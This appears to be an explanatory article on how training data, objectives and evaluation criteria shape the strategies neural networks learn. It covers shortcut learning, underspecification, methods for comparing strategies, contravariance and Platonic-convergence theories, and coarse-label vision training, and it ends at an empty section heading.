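# How human task specification shapes the cognitive strategies AI systems learn

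## What a task specification is and how strategies are compared

A task specification is the set of choices people make when they give an AI system a problem to learn. It includes the examples the system trains on (the training data), the quantity that training increases or decreases (the training objective), and the measure people use to judge or select the finished system (the evaluation criterion). Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks. In training, such a network learns a strategy, a procedure that nobody wrote down for getting from a photograph to the word "cow", or from a question to an answer. It is an open question how far the specification determines which strategy the network learns, and whether a network that learns a human task does it the way people do.

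This matters in practice because a model can score well using a strategy nobody wanted. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

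### Data, objective, criterion

The training objective in a specification can differ from the criterion used to judge the system. Developers train a language model on text, with the objective of giving high probability to whichever word comes next, and then often judge it by its answers to exam questions. The two are closer for an image classifier, where the objective penalises wrong labels on the training photographs and the criterion is the share of correct labels on photographs held back from training. The criterion also affects the result, but only when developers train several versions and keep the one that scores best.

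A network consists of units joined by weighted links. Each unit's activation depends on the weighted sum of the activations that feed into it, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a batch of examples, computes the objective from the network's outputs, and works backwards through the links to find whether slightly increasing each weight would improve or worsen the result. It shifts each weight a little in the better direction, then repeats the process with the next batch. Some objectives include a term for, say, the size of the weights, but in the basic case the objective depends only on the outputs. Two settings of the weights that produce the same outputs on the training examples therefore get the same score, even if they compute those outputs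 differently.

### Why equal answers do not imply equal strategies

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at separate levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to AI. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and internal representations that approximate this solution. The implementation level concerns the hardware, meaning the neurons in a brain or the weights and units in a network.

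Sorting a list shows how two systems can match at one level and differ at another. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Quicksort picks one item, puts everything smaller before it and everything larger after it, and repeats this within each part. Given any list of numbers, both return the same sorted list, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) use this pair in *Beyond accuracy* to distinguish a decision rule (a mapping from inputs to outputs) from a strategy (an algorithm that implements the mapping).

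A task specification works mainly at the computational level. Ku and colleagues point out that the training objective is one of the few things about a large network that people understand well, because people wrote it. The strategy belongs to the algorithmic level, where far less is known. (The word "algorithmic" causes some confusion here. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that earlier work applied it to the learning algorithm that adjusts the weights, whereas the algorithm that the finished network runs is a separate object of study.)

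A machine can do as well as a person without working like one. Animal researchers made the mistake of assuming otherwise before AI researchers did. In one case that Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues recount, rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, despite their poor colour vision, were actually smelling the paint.

### Cows on grass

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to label photographs "cow" or "no cow". Of the 1,000 training photographs, 500 show a cow standing on grass, and the other 500 show streets, kitchens and car parks with no animals or grass. The developer holds back another 200 photographs, 100 of each kind, as a test set. An "animal" rule, which outputs "cow" whenever an animal is present, scores 100% on both sets. So does a "grass" rule, which outputs "cow" whenever grass is present, with or without an animal.

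The developer now collects 100 cue-conflict images, 50 of a cow on a beach and 50 of an empty meadow, on which the two rules give different answers. The table shows how many images each rule labels "cow", along with invented results for a trained network.

| Photographs | "Animal" rule | "Grass" rule | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cows on grass (ordinary test) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 streets, kitchens, car parks (ordinary test) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
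| 50 cows on a beach | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 empty meadows | 0 | 50 | 45 |

The network classifies every image in the ordinary test correctly, but the cue-conflict images show that it mostly recognizes grass rather than cows. Its answers match the grass rule on 85 of these 100 images (it misses 40 cows on beaches and labels 45 meadows without cows as "cow") and the animal rule on the other 15.

Real networks behave like this. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues report classifiers that fail to recognize cows at the beach, and one that may label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. They call such a strategy a shortcut. It does well on the standard test but fails when conditions change, because it relies on cues the designers did not intend.

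A network can learn the grass rule because its training pipeline is underspecified. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. They distinguish this from cases where the unwanted cue raises the score. Some skin-lesion photographs, for example, show surgical ink where a doctor already suspected cancer. The ink can hold information that the rest of the image lacks, so a network that maximises accuracy on those photographs ought to use it. In the cow data, the grass adds no information beyond what the animal provides, so both rules score equally well and something other than the score determines which one the network learns.

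Changing the data partly helps. If the developer adds 50 examples of cows on beaches to the training set, the grass rule's score drops to 1,000 correct out of 1,050, about 95%, so training now pushes the system away from that rule. But a "grass or sand" rule still scores 100%.

### Methods for comparing strategies

**Cue-conflict tests** use items on which two candidate strategies give different answers, such as the beach cows and empty meadows. Researchers count how often the system follows each strategy. They can also give the same items to people, which is how they found that many image classifiers go by an object's texture where people go by its shape. The method can only distinguish between strategies that someone thought to test. A network that responds to the colour green would appear to follow the grass rule until someone tested it on brown grass or a green wall.

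**Error consistency.** This method needs no candidate strategies. It measures whether two systems fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. *Beyond accuracy* adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Agreement here means both systems are right on an item or both are wrong. Suppose two systems are each 80% accurate on 100 images. If their errors are independent, they are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Each system makes 20 errors, and we would expect 4 of these to fall on the same images. If 12 do, the systems disagree on 16 images and agree on 84, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Kappa would be 1 if all 20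 errors coincided and −0.25 if none did, since agreement would then be 0.60.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa as a rate of copying. When two systems are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. For example, a kappa of 0.5 means the two systems agree as much as they would if one copied half its responses from the other.

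People do not agree perfectly with one another, so agreement between pairs of people serves as the baseline. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of visual grouping, agreement across the 45 pairs among ten observers averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. In *Beyond accuracy*, on images whose texture and shape conflict, agreement averaged 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and a standard image network.

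A high kappa cannot show that two systems share a strategy, since Quicksort and Mergesort use different strategies and would still agree perfectly. Low values are more informative, but unequal accuracies cap the score. If one system is 95% accurate and another is 80% accurate, kappa cannot rise above about 0.35, even if the worse system makes every error the better one makes. Kappa is undefined when both systems are perfect. It is also noisy: Klein and colleagues found that with 400 trials the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines reported in earlier work. That general gap held up on reanalysis, but many published differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

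**Matching effort to human response times.** If two systems follow the same steps, items that need more steps should take both of them more effort. In people, researchers measure effort by response time. In a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, they count the tokens (words or pieces of words) in those steps. For example, *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) correlates the number of reasoning tokens for each item with the average human response time. Longer items take longer to read (length and response time correlated at 0.669), so the analysis first removes the effect of length from both quantities.

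A match in effort may mean only that hard items are hard for everybody. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which made this comparison on content-moderation dilemmas, states that such correlations do not establish a connection at the algorithmic level. Psychologists had a version of this argument in the 1970s over mental rotation. People take longer to compare two shapes the further they must mentally turn one of them, and some researchers concluded that the mental image passes through every angle in between. Pylyshyn (1979) replied that one can easily devise a model that produces the same response times using stored propositions and no image-like medium.

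**Representational similarity analysis** compares systems by their internal activity instead of their answers. Researchers show both systems the same stimuli, record the activity each stimulus evokes, and compute how far apart the activity patterns are for every pair of stimuli. Suppose the distances in one system are 0.2 for cow and horse, 0.9 for cow and truck, and 0.8 for horse and truck, while in the other they are 3, 10 and 9. The two sets of distances correlate perfectly, even though the systems may have no units in common and their activity may be measured on different scales. *Representational geometry* explains that the method is attractive because researchers don't have to work out which neuron in a brain corresponds to which unit in a network.

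Two systems can get a high similarity score even when they process their inputs differently. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built two artificial systems that transform their inputs by quite different functions. In one, similarity depends on the straight-line distance between inputs, and in the other on the angle between them. On a set of birds and bicycles, the two quantities happened to rise and fall together, and the systems' internal geometries correlated strongly. On dogs and aeroplanes, the geometries correlated weakly, so the high score had depended on the choice of stimuli.

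Low similarity scores can also mislead. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, took four model neurons with preferred directions evenly spaced around a circle and rotated them all by 45 degrees. An adjusted readout recovers the direction of a stimulus equally well after the rotation, but the measured similarity between stimuli 90 degrees apart changes from 0 to 0.5. Representational similarity analysis cannot show that two systems compute the same thing or, on its own, that they compute different things.

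In **causal intervention**, the remaining method, researchers change a network's internals and observe what happens to its output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) contrasts this with probing, in which researchers train a small, separate classifier to read some property off a network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers switch off some units and see which abilities suffer. The damage is hard to interpret because networks spread most information over many units, each with several roles.

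Activation patching is more precise. Researchers run a language model on "The capital of France is" and store its internal activity. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", which normally yields "Berlin", but replace one component's activity with its stored activity from the first run. If the output switches to "Paris", that component carries information that helps produce the answer. Repeating this for many components can isolate a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers have traced circuits for adding numbers this way.

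This is the most direct evidence about strategy that any of the methods gives, but it covers only the inputs tested. Griffiths and colleagues note that a well-known circuit for identifying who receives something in a sentence breaks under small changes of syntax. They also regard such interventions as impractical in people, so a study can establish a network's procedure in some detail without having an equally well-understood human procedure to compare it with.

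### What else shapes a strategy

The task is never the only influence on the strategy a system learns, because any finite set of examples fits many rules and every learner leans towards some of them. This tendency is called inductive bias. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate it with learners who are told that "1,2 -> 3" is a valid string and must propose another. One offers "3,4 -> 5", which continues along the number line, and another offers "3,4 -> 3", which stays close to the characters already seen.

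In a network, part of this bias comes from the architecture, the way its units are arranged and connected. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in images where the two shapes always appeared in different corners. The network could have used shape, size or location to solve the problem, and it learned location. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every point of an image, could not have used location on the same task. The learning rule also contributes to the bias. Networks tend to learn simple patterns shared by many examples when each adjustment of the weights is large, while smaller adjustments favour complex patterns and memorisation.

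The amount of training data matters as well as its content. Language models train on trillions of tokens, while a human learner is estimated to encounter 10 million to 100 million words. Griffiths and colleagues report that models trained on human-sized amounts of data have much less impressive linguistic abilities. Chance also matters, since D'Amour and colleagues found that training pipelines that differ only in their random seed (the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training) can produce networks that rely on different shortcuts.

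To show that the task produced a strategy, researchers need to change the content of the data, the objective or the criterion while holding the architecture, the amount of data and the learning rule fixed, preferably over several seeds. They can do this when they compare networks with one another, but not when they compare a network with a person, because the two also differ in hardware, experience and how they learn, and any of these could explain a difference in strategy.

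## Theories of how far a task determines its solution

Psychologists were inferring how minds work from the problems they have to solve well before modern neural networks existed. John Anderson named the method rational analysis in 1990. The researcher states a problem abstractly, works out the ideal solution, and uses that solution to explain what people do. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, places this method beside Marr's computational level and lists reasoning, categorisation and causal learning among the abilities that psychologists have studied in this way. For example, people who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived among tigers. The problem is therefore to learn from a few examples, and any good solution to it needs strong prior expectations about how animals divide into kinds, so we should expect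 people to have such expectations. (Researchers have since used the same reasoning to predict a language model's errors from its training on next-word prediction.)

Rational analysis mostly predicts a system's answers rather than the procedure that produces them, so it gives no reason to expect a system that sorts to use Quicksort rather than Mergesort. Inferring the strategy from the task also requires an argument that few strategies could solve the task at all.

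### The contravariance principle

In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued for a contravariance principle, which holds that, for networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions and those solutions are more alike. They wanted to explain why weighted sums of unit activity in a network trained only to do a task, such as recognising objects, predict the activity of real neurons, and why networks that do the task better usually predict the neurons better. If a hard task has few solutions, evolution and training may have found similar ones.

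This was a philosophical argument, with no measure of difficulty or of how many solutions a task has. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, supply definitions and prove theorems from them. They consider networks built in layers, in which each unit adds a constant to its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function $\varphi$. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If $z_\ell(x)$ is the list of sums that layer $\ell$ computes for input $x$, before the nonlinearity, then

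$$z_{\ell+1}(x) = W_{\ell+1}\,\varphi(z_\ell(x)) + b_{\ell+1}$$

where $W$ holds the weights and $b$ the constants.

Networks A and B are **weakly aligned** at layer $\ell$ if an affine map (weighted sums plus constants) converts A's values into B's on every task input $x$ without losing information: $z^B_\ell(x) = T z^A_\ell(x) + a$.

**Strong alignment** requires each unit $j$ in A to have its own partner $\pi(j)$ in B, whose value is the same up to rescaling: $z^B_{\pi(j)} = \alpha_j z^A_j$. Suppose A has two units with values $u$ and $v$, and B has two units with values $u+v$ and $u-v$. The layers are weakly aligned, since one can compute either pair from the other, but not strongly aligned.

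The difficulty measure $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of nonlinear units that layer $\ell$ must use for a network of the given design to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$. A ReLU unit counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its zero point and its output feeds into the next layer. Units that stay on one side don't count, because a unit that is always positive on the task passes its value along unchanged, which ordinary weights could do, and one that is always negative outputs zero.

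### Why aligned layers force aligned units

The proof relies on the bend in the ReLU's graph at zero. In the example above, suppose $v$ stays at 1 while $u$ rises from just below zero to just above it. A's first unit switches on at $u = 0$, so the values in A's next layer change slope there. In B, $u+v$ stays close to 1 and $u-v$ stays close to −1, so neither unit switches and the values in the next layer keep the same slope. An affine map cannot create a change in slope, and it can remove one only by discarding information. The next layers of A and B therefore cannot be weakly aligned.

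Now suppose two networks are weakly aligned at both layers. Their bends must then fall in the same places. A's unit $j$ bends where $z^A_j = 0$, so some unit in B must be zero at exactly the same points, and two affine functions with the same zeros are multiples of each other. Every used unit in A therefore has a rescaled copy in B. Since a network that solves the task to error $\varepsilon$ must use at least $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ of the $d_\ell$ units in the layer,

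$$\text{share of matched units} \;\geq\; \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}.$$

If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 60 of them, the theorem guarantees that at least 60% match. For an easy task that needs only 5, the guarantee falls to 5%.

Real networks are never exactly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version, in which the guarantee shrinks with the square of the misfit at the two layers. The guarantee contains a constant that they prove exists but do not calculate. Until someone calculates it, nobody can use the measured misfit between two real networks to work out how many of their units must match.

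### How alignment spreads back from the last layer

That theorem assumes weak alignment at two adjacent layers. Another explains where the alignment could come from, starting with two networks that agree only at the last layer considered. Each computes its values there as a sum of nonlinear pieces,

$$z_s(x) = b + \sum_j v_j\,\varphi(g_j(x))$$

where $g_j(x)$ is the value of unit $j$ one layer earlier and $v_j$ is its outgoing weights. If B reaches the same total (after an affine map) from different pieces, then one function has two different expansions of this kind. Yamins and Nayebi prove that this almost never happens when the layers are minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates another or could merge with others. The exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights. The pieces must therefore match, which makes the earlier layer strongly aligned, and the same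 argument then applies one layer further back.

The term "zippering" comes from a pattern that Thobani and colleagues reported in 2025 in image networks trained from different random seeds. The networks were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinearity, less aligned after it, and more aligned again at the next layer.

The approximate version of this theorem gives a weaker guarantee for deep networks. It allows a mismatch to grow by up to a factor of $L$ each time it is traced back one layer, and these factors multiply. If $L$ were 2 at every layer, the bound on the squared mismatch would grow by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million, over ten layers, so even a small disagreement at the output could leave no guarantee for the early layers.

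### Do large networks meet the assumptions?

Yamins and Nayebi think that large networks probably use a moderate or high share of the units in each layer. A standard vision transformer has layers of 768 and 3,072 units, which is not many for all the visual features it must represent. Language models also keep improving as developers enlarge them, which suggests that the extra units are useful. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that more units help but not that each unit is distinct from the rest, which minimality requires. Measuring the share would take experiments such as removing units or retraining with narrower layers, which Yamins and Nayebi leave to future work.

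The assumption of similar layered architectures is less of a problem. The proofs extend to networks of different widths and depths, as long as one can pair up their corresponding stages. They extend only partly to transformers, the design behind current language models. Each block of a transformer adds the outputs of two components to a running total called the residual stream. Weak alignment forces the individual parts to match inside the components but not in the residual stream, where two transformers could agree up to an affine map without having any units in common.

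The zero-volume result also assumes that training does not steer the weights towards the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would, but they have not ruled it out. They only speculate that saving energy would favour minimal networks in brains.

A more basic limit is that both kinds of alignment concern only the task's own inputs. In the cow example, a unit that detects cows and a unit that detects grass could take the same value on every training photograph, and so count as strongly aligned, but still respond differently to a cow on a beach.

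Some evidence supports the general idea. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues of recurrent networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves), in which harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar even as their weights became more different. Another prediction has less support so far. Duplicating a unit changes the scores in representational similarity analysis but not what an affine map can recover, so the theory implies that affine fits should track behaviour better than those scores do. Bo and colleagues found the reverse in 2024. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the theory does not cover many of the networks in that comparison, because they had random weights or performed poorly.

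### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Contravariance is about networks that solve the same task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that networks trained on different data with different objectives, even some on images and others on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because the same world produced all their data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

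"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measures convergence by finding each item's nearest neighbours inside each of two networks and computing the share of neighbours that the networks have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had neighbours more similar to one another's. The paper also compares vision models' neighbours among Wikipedia pictures with language models' neighbours among the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours resembled a vision model's.

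The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means an overlap of between one and two of each item's ten neighbours on average. Chance alone gives about 0.01 for a single pair of layers and 1,024 items, so the overlap is real, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with noise or poor alignment.

They suggest three causes. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, which is the contravariance principle applied to training on many tasks at once. Larger networks are also more likely to have the best representation within reach, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They add a proof for an idealised world, about networks trained to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Such a network does best when the similarity between its representations $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ of two items is

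$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and exactly one caption, pictures would occur together as often as their captions do, and both networks would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". As this account would suggest, more detailed captions gave higher alignment.

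Much of the apparent convergence depended on how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several standard similarity scores rise with the number of units in a layer, even for unrelated random data. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score highly by luck. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture, repeated the analysis, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

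They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's ability and one widely used score, based on similarities among all items, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable models agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that only local structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that their local and global scores differed in more than scale, because the local score measured which items are related and the global scores measured numerical similarities. The paper introduces a global score that also measures which items are related. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network,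 then counts how many links two models share, whatever their lengths. After the same correction, this overlap also generally rose with ability, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links had to agree too. So convergence extends beyond close neighbours, but it concerns which items go together much more than exact distances.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging on, and that the models alone are unlikely to explain the alignment because a representation also depends on the data used to probe it. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), similar internal structure is not enough to show that models represent the same reality. Two classifiers that had both learned the grass rule might have nearly identical internals even though neither was detecting cows.

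Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems trained to do many things well, since a system with one narrow job may do better with a shortcut. They add that developers often set out to imitate human reasoning, so models may become more human-like because of that choice, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Equally accurate models can still differ

D'Amour and colleagues give the main evidence against inferring a solution from success at a task. Their simplest case is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and only that difference can be estimated from the early data. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Both fit the early case counts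 equally well, but in this model about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second. The forecast a training program produces depends on the value of $D$ it starts from. Epidemiologists choose between such solutions using outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

The same thing happens with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from the genomes of a mostly British group. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that any of them can stand in for the others, and each predictor used a different selection of them. The predictors were about equally accurate on new British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. A predictor's accuracy in one group was only weakly correlated with its accuracy in the other (a rank correlation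 of 0.135).

They also trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies scored 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a spread of about 0.1 points, but their scores varied substantially on stress tests, which use inputs unlike the training data.

None of this contradicts the contravariance theorems, which cover only the task's own inputs, but it does limit what they can explain.

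### Human limits

Griffiths accepts that the problem shapes the solution, but argues that people and machines face different problems. People have limited time, and must learn everything they know from less than a million hours of experience. Their computation is limited because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. Their communication is also limited, because nobody can copy one brain's contents into another. Machines need not share any of these limits. The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on over 400 billion tokens, which would take more than 5,000 years to say aloud without a break.

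With enough computation, a system can plan all the way to the end and does not need subgoals. Computers have found the shortest solution to Rubik's cube from every position, never more than 20 moves, but those solutions sit in an enormous lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred move sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side, and their methods fit in a short booklet. Go experts have found some AI play alien because they could not identify a goal behind particular moves.

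One can write this difference into the objective. Instead of choosing just the action $a$ with the best expected result, a person also has to choose how much thinking to do. The ideal choice is the computation $c$ that maximises

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_c[u \mid a] - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_c[u \mid a]$ is how good the action looks after that computation. Once memory and thinking time carry a cost, the 50-move method can beat the 20-move one.

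On this view, developers who want a machine to work as people do should give it human constraints as well as the human task. One method, metalearning, adjusts a network's starting weights until it can learn each of many tasks from little data, much as evolution may have prepared people to learn quickly. However, the argument shows only that a machine without human limits does not need human strategies. It might still learn them, for instance because they are easy to find in training.

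### Goals that people set themselves

All these theories assume that the learner has a definite objective. Gershman (2025) argues in *Subjective functions* that people often make up their own. In a 2023 experiment by Chu and Schulz, 4- and 5-year-olds entered a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and others high enough that the children had to jump. Most took an easy one when told to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump for the high ones when invited to make a game of it. In a similar task, children told to get some stickers walked straight to the box, while most of those told to play followed a spiral marked on the floor. The children who played looked inefficient only when judged by the adults' objective rather than their own.

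Gershman proposes that people choose goals using what he calls a subjective function, which depends on the learner's own state as well as on the outside world. His main candidate is expected prediction error, or how much better a goal will turn out than the learner currently estimates:

$$U_g = V_g - \hat{V}_g$$

Here $V_g$ is the real value of pursuing goal $g$ and $\hat{V}_g$ is the learner's estimate. Suppose reaching the end of a maze is worth 0.9 and a newcomer estimates its value at 0.2. The difference of 0.7 makes the maze attractive. Once the newcomer learns the route, the estimate rises to 0.9, the difference falls to zero, and another goal becomes more appealing.

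This account of human motivation is still a proposal. Gershman has not yet turned it into a practical algorithm, and it remains to be seen whether it can quantitatively predict which goals people choose. In principle, a task specification could still describe people, because one can always rewrite the model as an ordinary task whose description includes the learner's internal state. But the proposal poses a problem for experiments, because a researcher who gives a person and a network the same instructions cannot assume that they have the same objective.

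### What the theories predict

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contravariance | Separately trained networks grow more alike as their shared task gets harder | Networks that use most of their units on a hard task but compute the answer differently |
| Platonic hypothesis | General-purpose models grow more alike as they improve, even across different tasks | Better models that agree less about which items belong together |
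| Underspecification | Networks that differ only in their seed agree on ordinary tests and diverge on unusual inputs | Close agreement on unusual inputs as well |
| Human limits | Limits on data or computation make a machine's strategies more human-like | Human-like strategies that appear just as often without the limits |
| Subjective functions | People depart most from a network's strategy when they are free to choose a goal | The same gap when the goal is fixed and clear |

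The theories' predictions differ most clearly as models grow. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the Platonic hypothesis to people. If brains share the common representation, larger models should match brain activity better, as should models trained on more tasks or on several kinds of data. Griffiths's argument gives no reason to expect this, since larger models usually train with even more data and computation than a person has.

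Contravariance is the hardest of the five theories to test, because nobody has measured $m_\ell$ for a large network. Small networks learn two different procedures, known as Clock and Pizza, for adding numbers around a clock face, but a defender can say the task was too easy to count against the theory. A fair test has to vary only the difficulty, for example by training the same network on the same photographs with coarser labels.

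## Vision and hearing networks trained with different objectives

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained the same network design from scratch many times on the same photographs. They varied only the labels, so that some networks had to tell apart 1,000 kinds of object and others as few as two broad groups. They then compared each network's internal activity with brain activity in people and monkeys, and with people's judgments of which objects are alike.

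### Training on coarser labels

The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard training set of about 1.26 million images in 1,000 categories. To make coarser labels, Mehta and Bonner ran every photograph through a pretrained source network. One source was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP turns each photograph into a list of 768 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. For CLIP, the first direction separated natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second separated big cats from fruit on branches.

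Along each direction $j$, the photographs in the upper half get the digit $b_j = 1$ and the rest get 0. With $n$ directions there are $2^n$ classes, and a photograph's class is

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{n} 2^{\,n-j}\, b_j$$

A photograph in the upper half on the first and third directions and the lower half on the second has the digits 101, so it belongs to class 5 (4 + 0 + 1) of the eight classes numbered 0 to 7. Each of CLIP's eight classes held between about 94,000 and 221,000 photographs. The new networks received only these labels from the source network, not its weights.

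The control networks had the same architecture, photographs and training settings but learned the original 1,000 categories. Only the final layer, which has one output per class, differed in size. Mehta and Bonner trained three networks of each main kind from different random seeds, and used representational similarity analysis to compare them with three sets of data:

- functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through blood oxygen, of eight people looking at natural scenes
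- electrode recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques looking at pictures of objects
- about 4.7 million judgments from some 12,000 people, who saw three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out

The researchers chose each network's best-matching layer on one set of images and reported that layer's score on another, which stops a network from scoring well through a lucky choice of layer.

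In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on eight broad classes matched the brain data at least as well as the 1,000-class networks. They did clearly better than the 1,000-class networks on the similarity judgments, and also beat every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP itself. Coarse-label networks trained on only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the training set, agreed with people's judgments more than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set. The pattern held in three larger architectures, though with one seed each.

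The brain result is weaker by another measure. When Mehta and Bonner used weighted sums of a network's unit activity to predict the response at each point in the scans, the coarse networks did nearly as well as the 1,000-class networks with eight classes and matched them only with 32. Training hardly mattered in early visual areas. The best match to the first stage of macaque visual cortex was an untrained network with random weights, so the architecture must account for that similarity.

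The content of the classes mattered a great deal. Mehta and Bonner also applied their procedure to raw pixel values, which produced classes that reflected properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these classes matched the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did.

The coarse networks' advantage on similarity judgments may come mostly from broad groups. Animals, food and vehicles formed well-separated clusters in both people's judgments and the coarse networks' activity, while the 1,000-class networks spread objects out more evenly. The eight-class network did better on 82% of objects when each was analyzed separately, but that analysis still compared each object with all 1,853 others. A gorilla's score therefore depends much more on its distance from engines and asparagus than on whether it is closer to a chimpanzee or a horse.

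### Human knowledge in the labels

The coarse labels may have carried human knowledge into the networks. CLIP was trained on captions people wrote, and AlexNet, another source network, on the 1,000 human categories. An eight-class label holds at most three bits of information, but Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that this does not limit how much knowledge went into drawing the class boundaries.

The researchers ran two controls without a source network. In the first, they sorted the 1,000 categories into eight classes by three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold in the hand or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model drafted the sorting and the researchers corrected it. Networks trained on these handcrafted classes matched the 1,000-class networks on the human brain data and beat them on similarity judgments, but did slightly worse than networks trained on CLIP's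 eight classes. The second control used WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, to replace each category with a broader term. These networks beat the 1,000-class control on similarity judgments from 10 classes upwards, but beat it on the brain data only at 57 classes. That result comes from one network per condition.

Both controls remove the pretrained network but still rely on human knowledge. Mehta and Bonner chose the three handcrafted distinctions because earlier studies had found that human visual cortex is organised around them, and people compiled WordNet. Their labels from DINOv3 address the objection better, because that network learned from images without captions or category labels. Networks trained on DINOv3's classes also beat the control on similarity judgments when there were eight or more classes, but not with two or four. Useful coarse classes therefore do not have to come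 from human words, although people still took and framed the photographs.

### Do harder tasks bring more convergence?

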